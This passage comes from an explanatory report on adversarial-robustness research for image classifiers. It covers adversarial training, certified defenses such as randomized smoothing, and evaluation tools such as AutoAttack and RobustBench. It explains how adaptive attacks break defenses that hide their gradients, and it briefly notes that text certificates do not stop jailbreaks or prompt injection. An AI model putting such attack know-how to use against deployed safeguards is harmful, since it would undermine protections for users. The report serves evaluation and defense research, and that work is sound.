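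The attack had turned some images into recognizable pictures of something else and left others with no clear object. The researchers added GPT-4 as a fourth rater and counted an image as valid if two of the four raters, or one person who felt confident, gave the original label. By that standard, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of those, the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The researchers point out that a more robust classifier therefore gives an attacker a better tool for making images that deceive people.

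Three raters from one team are too few to be conclusive. They also mislabeled some of the unaltered images, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The attack was designed to fool the classifier, and nobody knows how people would score against changes optimized to fool them, so the 90% figure is not comparable to a measure of the classifier's robustness.

Even so, the study weakens the case that the field failed. The classifier fell 26.3 points short of a perfect score, and people would have fallen 9.5 points short on the same images. About a third of the classifier's shortfall is therefore due to the test. The rest comes from images that people can still read and the classifier cannot. Removing the invalid images raises the classifier's score to 79.5% and people's to 96.5%, which leaves a gap of 17 points.

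The slowdown after 2020 also looks milder when progress is measured against a ceiling of 90%. Researchers closed 47% of the distance to that ceiling between 2017 and 2020, and 39% of the remaining distance between 2020 and 2024.

For security, however, even the record score is weak. Suppose an attacker can try ten random CIFAR-10 test images and needs to succeed on only one. If the classifier withstands the attack on each image with a probability of 75.3%, the attacker has a 94% chance of success. Adversarial training made progress on a hard scientific problem, but it did not produce a classifier that is reliable against a persistent attacker.

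### Did progress stop in 2024, or did the leaderboard?

The RobustBench leaderboard stopped gaining new models, at least for a time. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) reports that the newest model on it dates from 2024. Researchers kept publishing papers on adversarial training, but there is little evidence of a higher score.

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the last layer of the record classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues. The new layer compares the network's internal description of an image with the average description for each class and chooses the class with the closest match. Wang reports that this raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

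Wang acknowledges that the new layer obscures gradients, so he tested it with a custom set of attacks that includes parts of AutoAttack. This is better practice than was used for most of the broken defenses. But defenses with obscured gradients have a poor track record, and Wang designed both this defense and its test. The unmodified classifier scored 0.4 points higher on Wang's test than on the original, so the real lead over MeanSparse would probably be less than a point. Until other people have attacked the new defense, 75.3% is the safer figure for the record.

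Other recent work is less ambitious. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) proposes cleaning images before classifying them, and claims only to roughly match the best methods that use no extra data. The papers on one-step training try to reduce the computation that robustness requires. Progress on the standard task has probably nearly stopped, but we can't tell from the lack of new entries whether researchers tried and failed or moved on to other problems.

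### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered accuracy by about eight points. Papers on robust classifiers rarely make this comparison, but *VanillaBench* makes it for 186 models from RobustBench.

| Task | Models | Average loss against the best ordinary classifier (points) | Average loss against the same or a similar architecture (points) | Most robust model: clean / robust accuracy |
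|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 78.8% / 62.1% |

These figures come from the study's tables. Some of its captions don't match them, including one that gives every CIFAR-10 model a clean accuracy below 64%, which RobustBench's own scores show is wrong.

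Comparing models with similar architectures gives a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself, since the best ordinary classifier often has a more powerful design. The estimate is still rough because, for about half the models, nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact architecture, so the study used a related one. With exact matches only, the average loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The higher loss on CIFAR-100 suggests that adversarial training reduces accuracy more when a classifier has to tell many similar classes apart.

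*VanillaBench* describes the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models as narrowing over time, but its yearly figures for CIFAR-10 don't show a steady decline. The average robust model trailed the best ordinary one by 6.4 points in 2018, 14.9 in 2020, 6.3 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024. Ordinary classifiers improved quickly in the first two years, and robust ones took until 2023 to bring the gap back to its 2018 level.

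Even the smaller gaps matter to a company. The most robust CIFAR-10 model makes 64 mistakes per thousand unaltered images, while the best ordinary model makes five. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image and all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images it receives. Few products face attacks that often. A company might still accept the extra mistakes where a single successful attack does great harm, as in detecting malicious files, but it would gain protection against only one narrow type of change.

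### What robustness to one norm leaves out

The simplest gap in robustness is against larger changes to the image. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation*, a one-step method scored 44.4% at a budget of 8/255, 30.3% at 12/255, 19.1% at 16/255 and 6.8% at 32/255. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because large enough changes destroy the picture.

An attack limited by a different norm can do as much damage while changing only a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested robust classifiers against an attacker who may change only 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, but by any amount. Under the best attacks, a strong network trained for the ℓ2 norm classified less than 10% of images correctly, while a smaller network trained against changes to a few pixels classified about a third correctly.

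Better training for this attacker can raise the score. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports 63.0% for a network of the same small size and 78.6% for a more modern design, though under an older set of attacks. Adversarial training can therefore work for several kinds of change, but developers have to know which kind to train for, and they don't know in advance which kind real attackers will use. The digit classifier had the same weakness. It lost all its robust accuracy when Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker repaint the background.

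Some protection does carry over to kinds of changes not used in training, though the standard score does not measure how much. Mądry and colleagues found that their digit classifier, trained only for the ℓ∞ norm, also resisted fairly large changes under the ℓ2 norm. RobustBench's website cites research in which norm-based training helped against unseen kinds of changes, and lists this among the reasons to keep studying norm-based robustness.

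Researchers also hoped that robust classifiers would categorize images as people do. Earlier experiments gave some support for this, because people tended to agree with the robust classifier on images made so that it and an ordinary classifier disagreed. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) instead compared robust classifiers with each other. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four leading ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, for example with one answering "lion" and the other "garbage truck". Sixty people then chose between the two answers.

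Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because two classifiers that always disagree must average exactly 50% between them. The experiment could still have found one classifier that matched people well while its rivals did badly, but it did not. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier with human-like categories scored about 86%.

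Their second test avoids the problem by showing the same pictures to 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making them. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The study did not include ordinary classifiers, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brought these models closer to human judgment. Among the 17, however, the more robust models were not significantly closer to human judgment than the less robust ones.

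## What did the mathematical guarantees cover?

Researchers can now prove, for a large share of test images, that no change within a stated size limit will alter a classifier's answer. These limits are very small. In the best-known result, from 2022, a classifier correctly labeled 71% of ImageNet images, with proof that no change of ℓ2 size below 0.5 would alter those labels. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph, moves each color value by about a third of one step on the usual 0–255 scale. Researchers obtain these proofs, called certificates, by calculating bounds on what each layer of a network can output, by building networks whose output can only change slowly as the input changes, or by taking a vote among the classifier's answers on many noisy copies of an image.

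### Calculating bounds layer by layer

Adversarial training relies on PGD's estimate of the worst-case loss, which can be too low to support a certificate. Interval bound propagation calculates lower and upper limits on the value that each number inside the network could take, which gives an estimate that is never too low.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) illustrates this with a toy network that calculates y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If an attacker can set x₁ and x₂ anywhere between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2. The ReLU's output therefore lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. If y is the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog", no permitted change can put "dog" ahead.

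The bounds are always valid but often much too wide, because the method ignores how numbers depend on each other. For example, x − x is always zero, but if x lies between −1 and 1, the method gives a range from −2 to 2. According to Mao and colleagues, this error grows exponentially with the number of layers. Exact methods avoid it by splitting the problem into many cases, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

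Certified training deals with this by changing the network to minimize the upper bound on the loss, which makes its bounds tight enough to be useful. Several newer methods combine the interval estimate, which is too high, with the PGD estimate, which is too low.

Mao and colleagues carefully tuned six certified training methods and compared them on the same network design. On CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best method reached 35.4% certified accuracy and 54.3% clean accuracy. With ordinary training, the same design reached 91.3% clean accuracy.

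Adversarial training with PGD gave the network 78.7% clean accuracy and 35.9% robust accuracy, and a newer form of adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 42.5%. However, the verification program could not certify any of the first ten images for either trained network, even with 1,000 seconds per image. Training for a proof lowered clean accuracy by about 24 points, and the best certified accuracy was about seven points below the 42.5% robust accuracy. It was even further below the record robust accuracy for adversarial training at this budget, 75.3%, though that classifier used a different architecture and millions of synthetic images.

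Progress at this budget has been slow. Interval training with improvements from 2021 certified 35.3% of images once Mao and colleagues had tuned it, only 0.1 points less than the best method from 2024. The newer method's main advantage was its clean accuracy, which was six points higher. At the smaller budget of 2/255, newer methods did better, raising certified accuracy from 56.0% to 64.4%. Mao and colleagues found that earlier papers had overstated such gains by comparing new methods with poorly tuned versions of old ones, though the certificates in those papers were still valid.

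### Networks whose output changes slowly

A function has a Lipschitz constant of K if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than K times that distance. Suppose a network outputs a positive number for "cat" and a negative number for "dog". If it outputs 0.8 for a photograph and K is 1, an attacker must move the photograph by at least 0.8 to change the answer. The distance within which the answer provably stays the same, called the certified radius, is the size of the output divided by K. Calculating it takes a single run of the network.

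It is hard to find a small value of K that is certain to be correct. The usual bound multiplies the constants of all the layers, so ten layers with a constant of 2 have a combined bound of 1,024. The certified radius in the example would then be less than 0.001. The network may be far less sensitive than the bound implies, because one layer may shrink a change that the previous layer stretched, and multiplying the constants does not account for this.

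Researchers therefore build Lipschitz networks from layers that never stretch their input. The main component is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network.

This restriction makes networks slow to train and limits what they can learn. Most Lipschitz networks had no more than 32 million parameters and did badly on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a way to keep the matrices orthogonal during training with less computation, which let them build networks with up to two billion parameters. Their best network certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, with 41.0% clean accuracy. The earlier Lipschitz network they compared it with certified 14.2%.

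For a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network that certified 41.2% of images and had 57.0% clean accuracy. This was slightly better than the 40.7% certified by an earlier network with 86 million parameters, which was trained with the help of synthetic images. Hu and colleagues did not use synthetic images on ImageNet. Their results kept improving as they made the networks wider, so larger Lipschitz networks may do better.

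### How a vote over noisy copies yields a proof

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of what happens inside the network. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every number in each copy, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with standard deviation σ. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how much an attacker must alter the image to change that answer.

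Suppose the classifier labels at least a share p of the noisy copies "cat". When an attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. How many "cat" votes are lost depends on which parts of the surrounding space the classifier labels "dog". The defender knows only p, so the proof has to cover the worst possible arrangement. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's movement, with everything on the far side labeled "dog".

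Only the position along the attacker's path now matters, and along any straight line the noise is a simple bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. If a share p of the copies falls on the "cat" side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. After the attacker moves the image a distance r toward the boundary, the share of votes for "cat" is

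Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

"Cat" keeps its majority while this share is above one half, which is true as long as the expression in the outer brackets is positive. The certified radius is therefore

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. A change of size 0.3 could at worst reduce the vote for "cat" from 90% to 75%, and one of size 0.64 could reduce it to 50%. When there are more than two classes, this formula treats all the other votes as votes for one class, so it may understate the radius but never overstates it.

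The proof works for any classifier, however large. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote share alone cannot justify a larger radius. To certify a larger one, researchers need a classifier that recognizes noisy images better.

Nobody can calculate a neural network's vote share exactly, so the defender estimates it from a sample. The defender then sets p low enough to be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least p. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies are classified as "cat", p is about 0.89 and the radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.61. Even a unanimous vote guarantees a radius of only 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000. Large radii therefore require heavy noise, which makes the picture harder to recognize. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, clean accuracy was 67% with σ at 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

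### How small is a radius of 0.5?

A typical ImageNet classifier takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly over them, each number changes by

0.5 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0013

on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about a third of one step of 1/255. An attacker restricted to whole steps could change about 16,000 of the numbers, or 11%, by one step each. The attacker could also concentrate the change, for example by moving 100 numbers about 13 steps each or one number by half its range.

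The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ at 0.25, the noise typically moves each number by dozens of steps, and its total ℓ2 size is nearly 200 times the radius of 0.5.

This calculation also shows why certified accuracies for different norms are not comparable. If an attacker changes every number in an ImageNet image, an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 holds only if each change is below a third of a step. The usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet allows changes of four steps, twelve times as much.

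### The record on ImageNet

PixelDP, an early version of smoothing, was the first method to certify a classifier on full-size ImageNet images. Cohen and colleagues then proved a much larger radius for the same vote share, and later researchers trained classifiers specifically to withstand the noise. The table shows certified accuracy at two ℓ2 radii, with clean accuracy in brackets. The figures up to 2022 come from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), which took the earlier ones from the original papers.

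| Year | Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | PixelDP | 16.0% (33.0%) | – |
| 2019 | Cohen and colleagues | 49.0% (67.0%) | 37.0% (57.0%) |
| 2020 | MACER, which trains a network to have large certified radii | 57.0% (68.0%) | 43.0% (64.0%) |
| 2022 | Boosting, which combines several networks | 57.0% (65.6%) | 44.6% (57.0%) |
| 2022 | Carlini and colleagues, with off-the-shelf models | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
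| 2025 | Sun and colleagues, with noise chosen for each image | 60.6% (74.0%) | 48.0% (74.0%) |
| 2026 | Hu and colleagues, with a Lipschitz network | – | 22.4% (41.0%) |

The result from Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, is lower than the 2022 one because they wanted a classifier that works at both small and large radii. A classifier that uses light noise cannot certify large radii, and one that uses heavy noise does badly at small radii. They trained a second network to choose the noise level for each image, and certified that choice by smoothing as well. When they reran the 2022 method with σ fixed at 0.5, it scored higher than theirs at radii of 0.5 and 1.0 but certified nothing at 2.0, where theirs certified 17.0% of images.

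### Where the 2022 gain came from

Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by 14 percentage points using models that other people had built for other purposes. They combined a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, with a leading image classifier. Their method adds noise to an image, removes it with the diffusion model in a single step, and classifies the result. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the most common classification. They retrained neither model, and the method fits in fewer than 15 lines of code.

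Earlier attempts suggest that the quality of the general-purpose models accounts for much of the improvement. In 2020, other researchers put a custom noise remover in front of an ordinary classifier and certified 33% of ImageNet images at this radius. In 2021, another researcher used a diffusion model and certified 41%. Carlini and colleagues think the diffusion models of that time were probably not good enough. Over the same period, the best result from specialized training stayed at 57%.

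Some of the gain came from the classifier's extra training data, which the specialized methods did not use. On CIFAR-10, where one specialized method also had extra data, the advantage at a radius of 0.5 was much smaller. The off-the-shelf models certified 63.0% of images, compared with 63.4% for the specialized method, and reached 65.5% after some additional training. Specialized methods remained ahead at large radii. At a radius of 3 on ImageNet, the best certified 23.4% of images, compared with 13.1% for the off-the-shelf models. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model invents details that belong to the wrong class.

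The same weakness appears in other tasks. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) applied diffusion denoising to images before a general-purpose vision model processed them. With heavy noise, performance on unaltered images fell by 14% to 33% in classification, image search and object outlining, and by up to 57% in depth estimation. Light noise did little harm but left the model open to attack. Classification accuracy fell to 2.2% under the strongest of three attacks, even though that attack did not account for the denoising. These experiments measured resistance to particular attacks and did not produce certificates.

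The 2022 result gives funders a reason to prefer robustness work that can benefit from progress elsewhere. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to any classifier, so certified accuracy can rise whenever someone builds a better classifier or noise remover. General-purpose models overtook specialized training within a few years, at least for small radii. A 2019 grant for the proof would probably have had a more lasting effect than one for another training method.

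Waiting for better general-purpose models would not have been enough, because a better image generator would not have certified anything without the proof. The case for a grant is less clear for the 2022 paper, because someone had connected diffusion models to smoothing a year earlier. Other researchers would probably have reached a similar result soon after good diffusion models became public.

### What the certificates cost

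Smoothing takes a lot of computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) say in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that a tight certificate usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images with 100,000 runs each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds to certify one small CIFAR-10 image by standard smoothing with 10,000 copies, and 23 seconds with their own method.

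A company that wants only the answer, without a certified radius, can use fewer copies. But it still has to take the vote, because the guarantee applies to the vote's result, not the underlying network. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, estimate that each prediction takes hundreds to thousands of runs, which they consider too slow for real-time use.

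Some researchers are trying to avoid most of these runs. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then calibrates the predictions to give a guarantee that holds with high probability. Lin and colleagues replace the noisy runs with a mathematical approximation of how noise affects the network's output, and report that this makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. But their confidence calculation applies to votes drawn from the approximation. If the approximation overstates how often the real network would answer "cat", the certified radius could be too large, so their certified accuracies need more caution than those based on real votes.

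The loss of clean accuracy may be harder to accept than the computation required. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used labels 88.6% of ImageNet images correctly on its own. With smoothing, its accuracy fell to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.

### What a certificate is worth

No later attack can overturn a certificate, provided the proof and the code are correct and the attacker stays within the budget. That sets certificates apart from the defenses that looked strong until someone designed a better attack. Cohen and colleagues' figure of 49% is as valid now as it was in 2019. Funders can therefore expect a certified result to be unusually durable, even if it covers very little.

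Certificates from smoothing carry a small risk of error because they rely on random sampling. At 99.9% confidence for each image, an average of up to about 50 in 50,000 certificates could be wrong. Interval bounds and Lipschitz networks don't have this sampling error.

A certificate also helps with an image that someone may already have altered. If the classifier labels the image "cat" with a certified radius of 0.5, it gives every image within that distance the same label. That includes the original if the attacker changed it by less than 0.5, so the defender doesn't need to know what the original looked like. But the label may be wrong, and the certificate does not cover larger changes such as cropping.

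Zhang and colleagues instead certify that a detector will reject every altered image that fools the classifier. A small change cannot push an image far past the boundary between two classes, so an altered image that fools the classifier must lie close to that boundary. The detector therefore rejects any image that is too close to it. Given a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network, this catches every successful attack within the limit on the size of the change, but it can also reject many unaltered images.

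For ordinary networks, where no useful constant is known, Zhang and colleagues estimate one near each image. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every successful attack tested within the budget, but only 62% to 82% of those rejections could be formally certified. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarially training the network reduced this false-alarm rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

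### Certificates for language models

Existing certificates for language models cover narrow kinds of change. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a system that uses a language model to detect attacks on computer networks. The method adds noise to numerical features of the network traffic, so the certificate covers small ℓ2 changes to those numbers.

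The researchers attacked the system with inputs designed to fool a different, simpler model. In every test, the share of inputs that withstood the attack was higher than the certified share, by up to 30 percentage points, as expected if the certified share is a valid lower bound. They attribute the size of the gap to using only 200 noisy copies per input, which makes the certificate conservative. The gap may also reflect a weak attack, since the inputs were designed for another model.

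This kind of certificate offers no protection against jailbreaks or prompt injection, in which the attacker chooses the words. An attacker can't change a word by a fraction of a step, so a certificate for text has to limit the attacker in some other way, such as allowing only a few swaps from a list of synonyms or a fixed number of added words. Those limits don't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole message. Certificates also work better for a filter that labels messages "harmful" or "harmless" than for a chatbot, because the filter chooses from a fixed set of answers and a proof can show that its choice is stable.

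## Which evaluation methods lasted, and did later researchers use them?

The methods for testing defenses have lasted much longer than most of the defenses. Image researchers still use rules published in 2019 and score new classifiers with AutoAttack, released in 2020. Language model researchers adopted the vocabulary and built similar benchmarks, but in 2025 many still tested defenses only against fixed lists of old attacks.

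### The rules of 2019

In February 2019, nine researchers published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide based on what they had learned from the failed image defenses. They included Nicolas Papernot, who had helped develop defensive distillation, and Aleksander Mądry, whose adversarial training had withstood attacks. The guide is the same paper that defended small changes as a research task.

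Carlini and colleagues begin with the threat model. Without one, a claim of robustness is hard to test fairly, because either no experiment can count against it or anyone can refute it by changing an image so much that it shows something else. Attackers must also stay within the threat model. If developers claim that a defense withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, someone who fools it with another kind of change has learned something useful but has not disproved the claim.

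An evaluation must also assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Cryptographers have assumed this since the 19th century, because they cannot count on keeping a design secret. A defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by using the system. For example, a defender may keep secret the random noise generated anew for each image, but not a single random vector added to every output, because an attacker can find that vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

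Developers therefore have to test with adaptive attacks. Running existing attacks with their usual settings isn't enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defenses. Someone who has spent months on a defense must then try as hard as possible to break it. In their 2017 study of detectors, Carlini and Wagner included an attacker who didn't know about the detector, solely to show that some detectors failed even against this attacker. By 2019 they regretted not making that purpose clear, and they asked others to stop citing the study as a reason to test against such a weak attacker.

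Developers should release their code and the trained model, ideally with a single command that classifies an image. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as testing them.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

An attack can fail because the defense works or because the attack itself is flawed. Carlini and colleagues list checks that help researchers tell which. Most of these checks compare two tests where researchers know in advance which attack should succeed more often.

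| Check | What should happen | Likely fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a many-step attack with a one-step attack | The many-step attack succeeds more often | The many-step attack has bad settings, such as steps that are too large |
| Raise the perturbation budget | Accuracy falls, and with no limit it reaches zero | The attack has a bug or follows a useless gradient |
| Double the number of steps | The success rate stays the same | The attack stopped too early |
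| Run an attack that uses no gradients | It succeeds less often than the gradient attack | The defense masks its gradients |
| Try 10,000 or more random changes to each image | They succeed less often than the main attack | The main attack is missing changes it should find |
| Hold a randomized defense's random choices fixed | The attack succeeds | The attack isn't working, so its failure says nothing about the randomness |
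| Remove the parts meant to provide protection | The attack succeeds | Some other part of the system is blocking the attack |

These checks take little work compared with designing a new attack, and some would have caught famous mistakes. In one case, Sabre's accuracy rose when its developers ran their own attack on it. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a working attack cannot raise accuracy.

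The guide also explains how to combine results from different attacks. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, and each of two attacks fools it on 30 of them, with 10 in common. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%. But an attacker can choose whichever attack works on a given image, and at least one works on 50 of them, so the correct figure is 50%.

Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to treat the checklist as a form to fill in. They wrote that a useless defense might pass every item, and that some of the strongest defenses known at the time did not. A later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist item by item, and shows how filling it in can go wrong. Under "State a precise threat model", it lists components the defense lacks, such as a detector, but gives no budget or goal for the attacker. Its list of adaptive attacks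 includes a standard attack from 2016 alongside one designed for the model.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) is a better example. The researchers plotted accuracy against the size of the allowed perturbation and confirmed that it fell smoothly to 0%. They also showed that extra attack steps stopped making a difference, and that an extended version of AutoAttack, which used five times the compute, raised attack success by only 0.08%. These checks rule out several common evaluation errors, though they don't prove that the classifier is robust.

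### Four attacks with no settings to choose

Developers who follow a checklist still have to tune the attacks themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guide could get their tests wrong. They blamed the lack of a test that worked without adjustment for each new defense, and built AutoAttack to provide one.

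Two of its attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with steps of twice the budget and check progress at set intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, the attack halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. This lets it explore the permitted range early on and refine the result later.

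One version raises the ordinary loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to defeat the kind of masking seen in defensive distillation. In its basic form it is

DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the logit for the correct class, z_w is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If a classifier gives a photograph of a cat logits of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "horse", the loss is −(3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or −0.5. Multiply every logit by 100 and it is still −0.5, because the factor cancels. The gradient therefore keeps its size however large the logits become. On one CIFAR-10 classifier with very large logits, the version with the ordinary loss left 79.7% accuracy, and the version with a variant of the new loss left 41.2%. This variant, the one AutoAttack uses, aims at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes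 in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, which makes it less dependent on the loss. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help, so hiding the gradient is not enough to stop it. AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any of the four succeeds, as the 2019 guide recommends.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers that don't use randomness. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining classifier, whose developers had run their own attack from 180 starting points, the reported and new figures differed by 0.03 percentage points. Croce and Hein also ran an adapted version in nine tests of randomized defenses, and robust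 accuracy fell in all nine, by more than 10 percentage points in seven.

Most developers had overstated their scores only modestly, however. Among the 46 classifiers in the paper's main results, the median drop was about four points, and the classifier of Mądry and colleagues lost three. The large errors mattered because they changed the ranking. One defense fell from a reported score of 66.9%, far above Mądry's, to 26.9%, far below it. Anyone who used the published scores to choose a method to build on could have picked one much worse than the method it was meant to replace.

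### How RobustBench decides what to admit

AutoAttack works well only on certain kinds of classifier, so Croce and colleagues excluded three kinds from the RobustBench leaderboard: those whose gradient is zero, those that make random choices, and those that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. These defenses often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust, and each needs an attack designed for it.

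Developers must also have a public paper and share the trained classifier with the leaderboard's maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a classifier using the developers' own test results, but they mark it as unverified. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard shows the lower score from that attack beside the AutoAttack score.

AutoAttack's maintainers built one of the 2019 checks into the software. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, AutoAttack prints a warning that the score may be too high. The maintainers added the warning after finding that 30 restarts of Square Attack cut one classifier's AutoAttack score by more than half.

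These restrictions made the scores more trustworthy but limited which defenses the leaderboard could evaluate. The ban on random choices excludes randomized smoothing, which produced the best certificates on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues acknowledged the possible bias and said they would lift the restrictions if someone developed a reliable standard test for the excluded defenses.

An earlier site, RobustML, had no such limits. It collected developers' claims and relied on volunteers to test them, but too few did, and the site fell behind the research. RobustBench could give every eligible entry a reasonably strong test without waiting for a volunteer.

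### Why a fixed test can be overfitted

Because AutoAttack is public and never changes, developers can adapt to it without meaning to. A team might try 20 versions of a defense and keep the one with the highest AutoAttack score. That version may score well because it resists attacks in general or only because it happens to obstruct AutoAttack's four attacks, and the score alone doesn't show which. Ensemble Everything Everywhere did well under AutoAttack but collapsed under attacks designed specifically for that defense.

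Researchers can also overfit attacks to particular models. Before RobustBench, they often tested new attacks on the same two well-known models. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 classifier, the best and second-best attacks came to differ by only 0.03 points, too little to show which would work better on other models.

One remedy is to run the standard test harder and look for warning signs. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reran AutoAttack with twice as many PGD steps and more restarts. Most of the defenses it compared lost very little accuracy, but SODEF, an earlier defense, lost about nine points. Gradient-free attacks also did better than AutoAttack's gradient attacks on SODEF and one other defense, which is a sign of gradient masking according to the 2019 checklist.

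*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a more direct way to test an attack. Researchers convert the defended classifier into a two-class version in which every test image is guaranteed to have at least one permitted change that fools it. They then run the developers' attack, which is too weak if it can't find such a change. One published attack succeeded on only 4% of images. After the researchers corrected how it handled some of the network's layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, it succeeded on all of them. A few flawed evaluations still passed the test, so passing increases confidence in an evaluation but doesn't prove it is sound.

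Others have tried to automate the diagnosis. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes signs of failure that software can detect during a gradient attack, without running a separate gradient-free attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing tool, detected masking in 11 of 12 configurations known to have it. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that even simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's changes at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. This is a fair warning against treating a leaderboard score as a measure of the risk to a real product. But AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors. Adding a detector to a classifier creates a new defense that needs its own adaptive attack, and such attacks had already defeated earlier detectors.

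### How well the norms held for images

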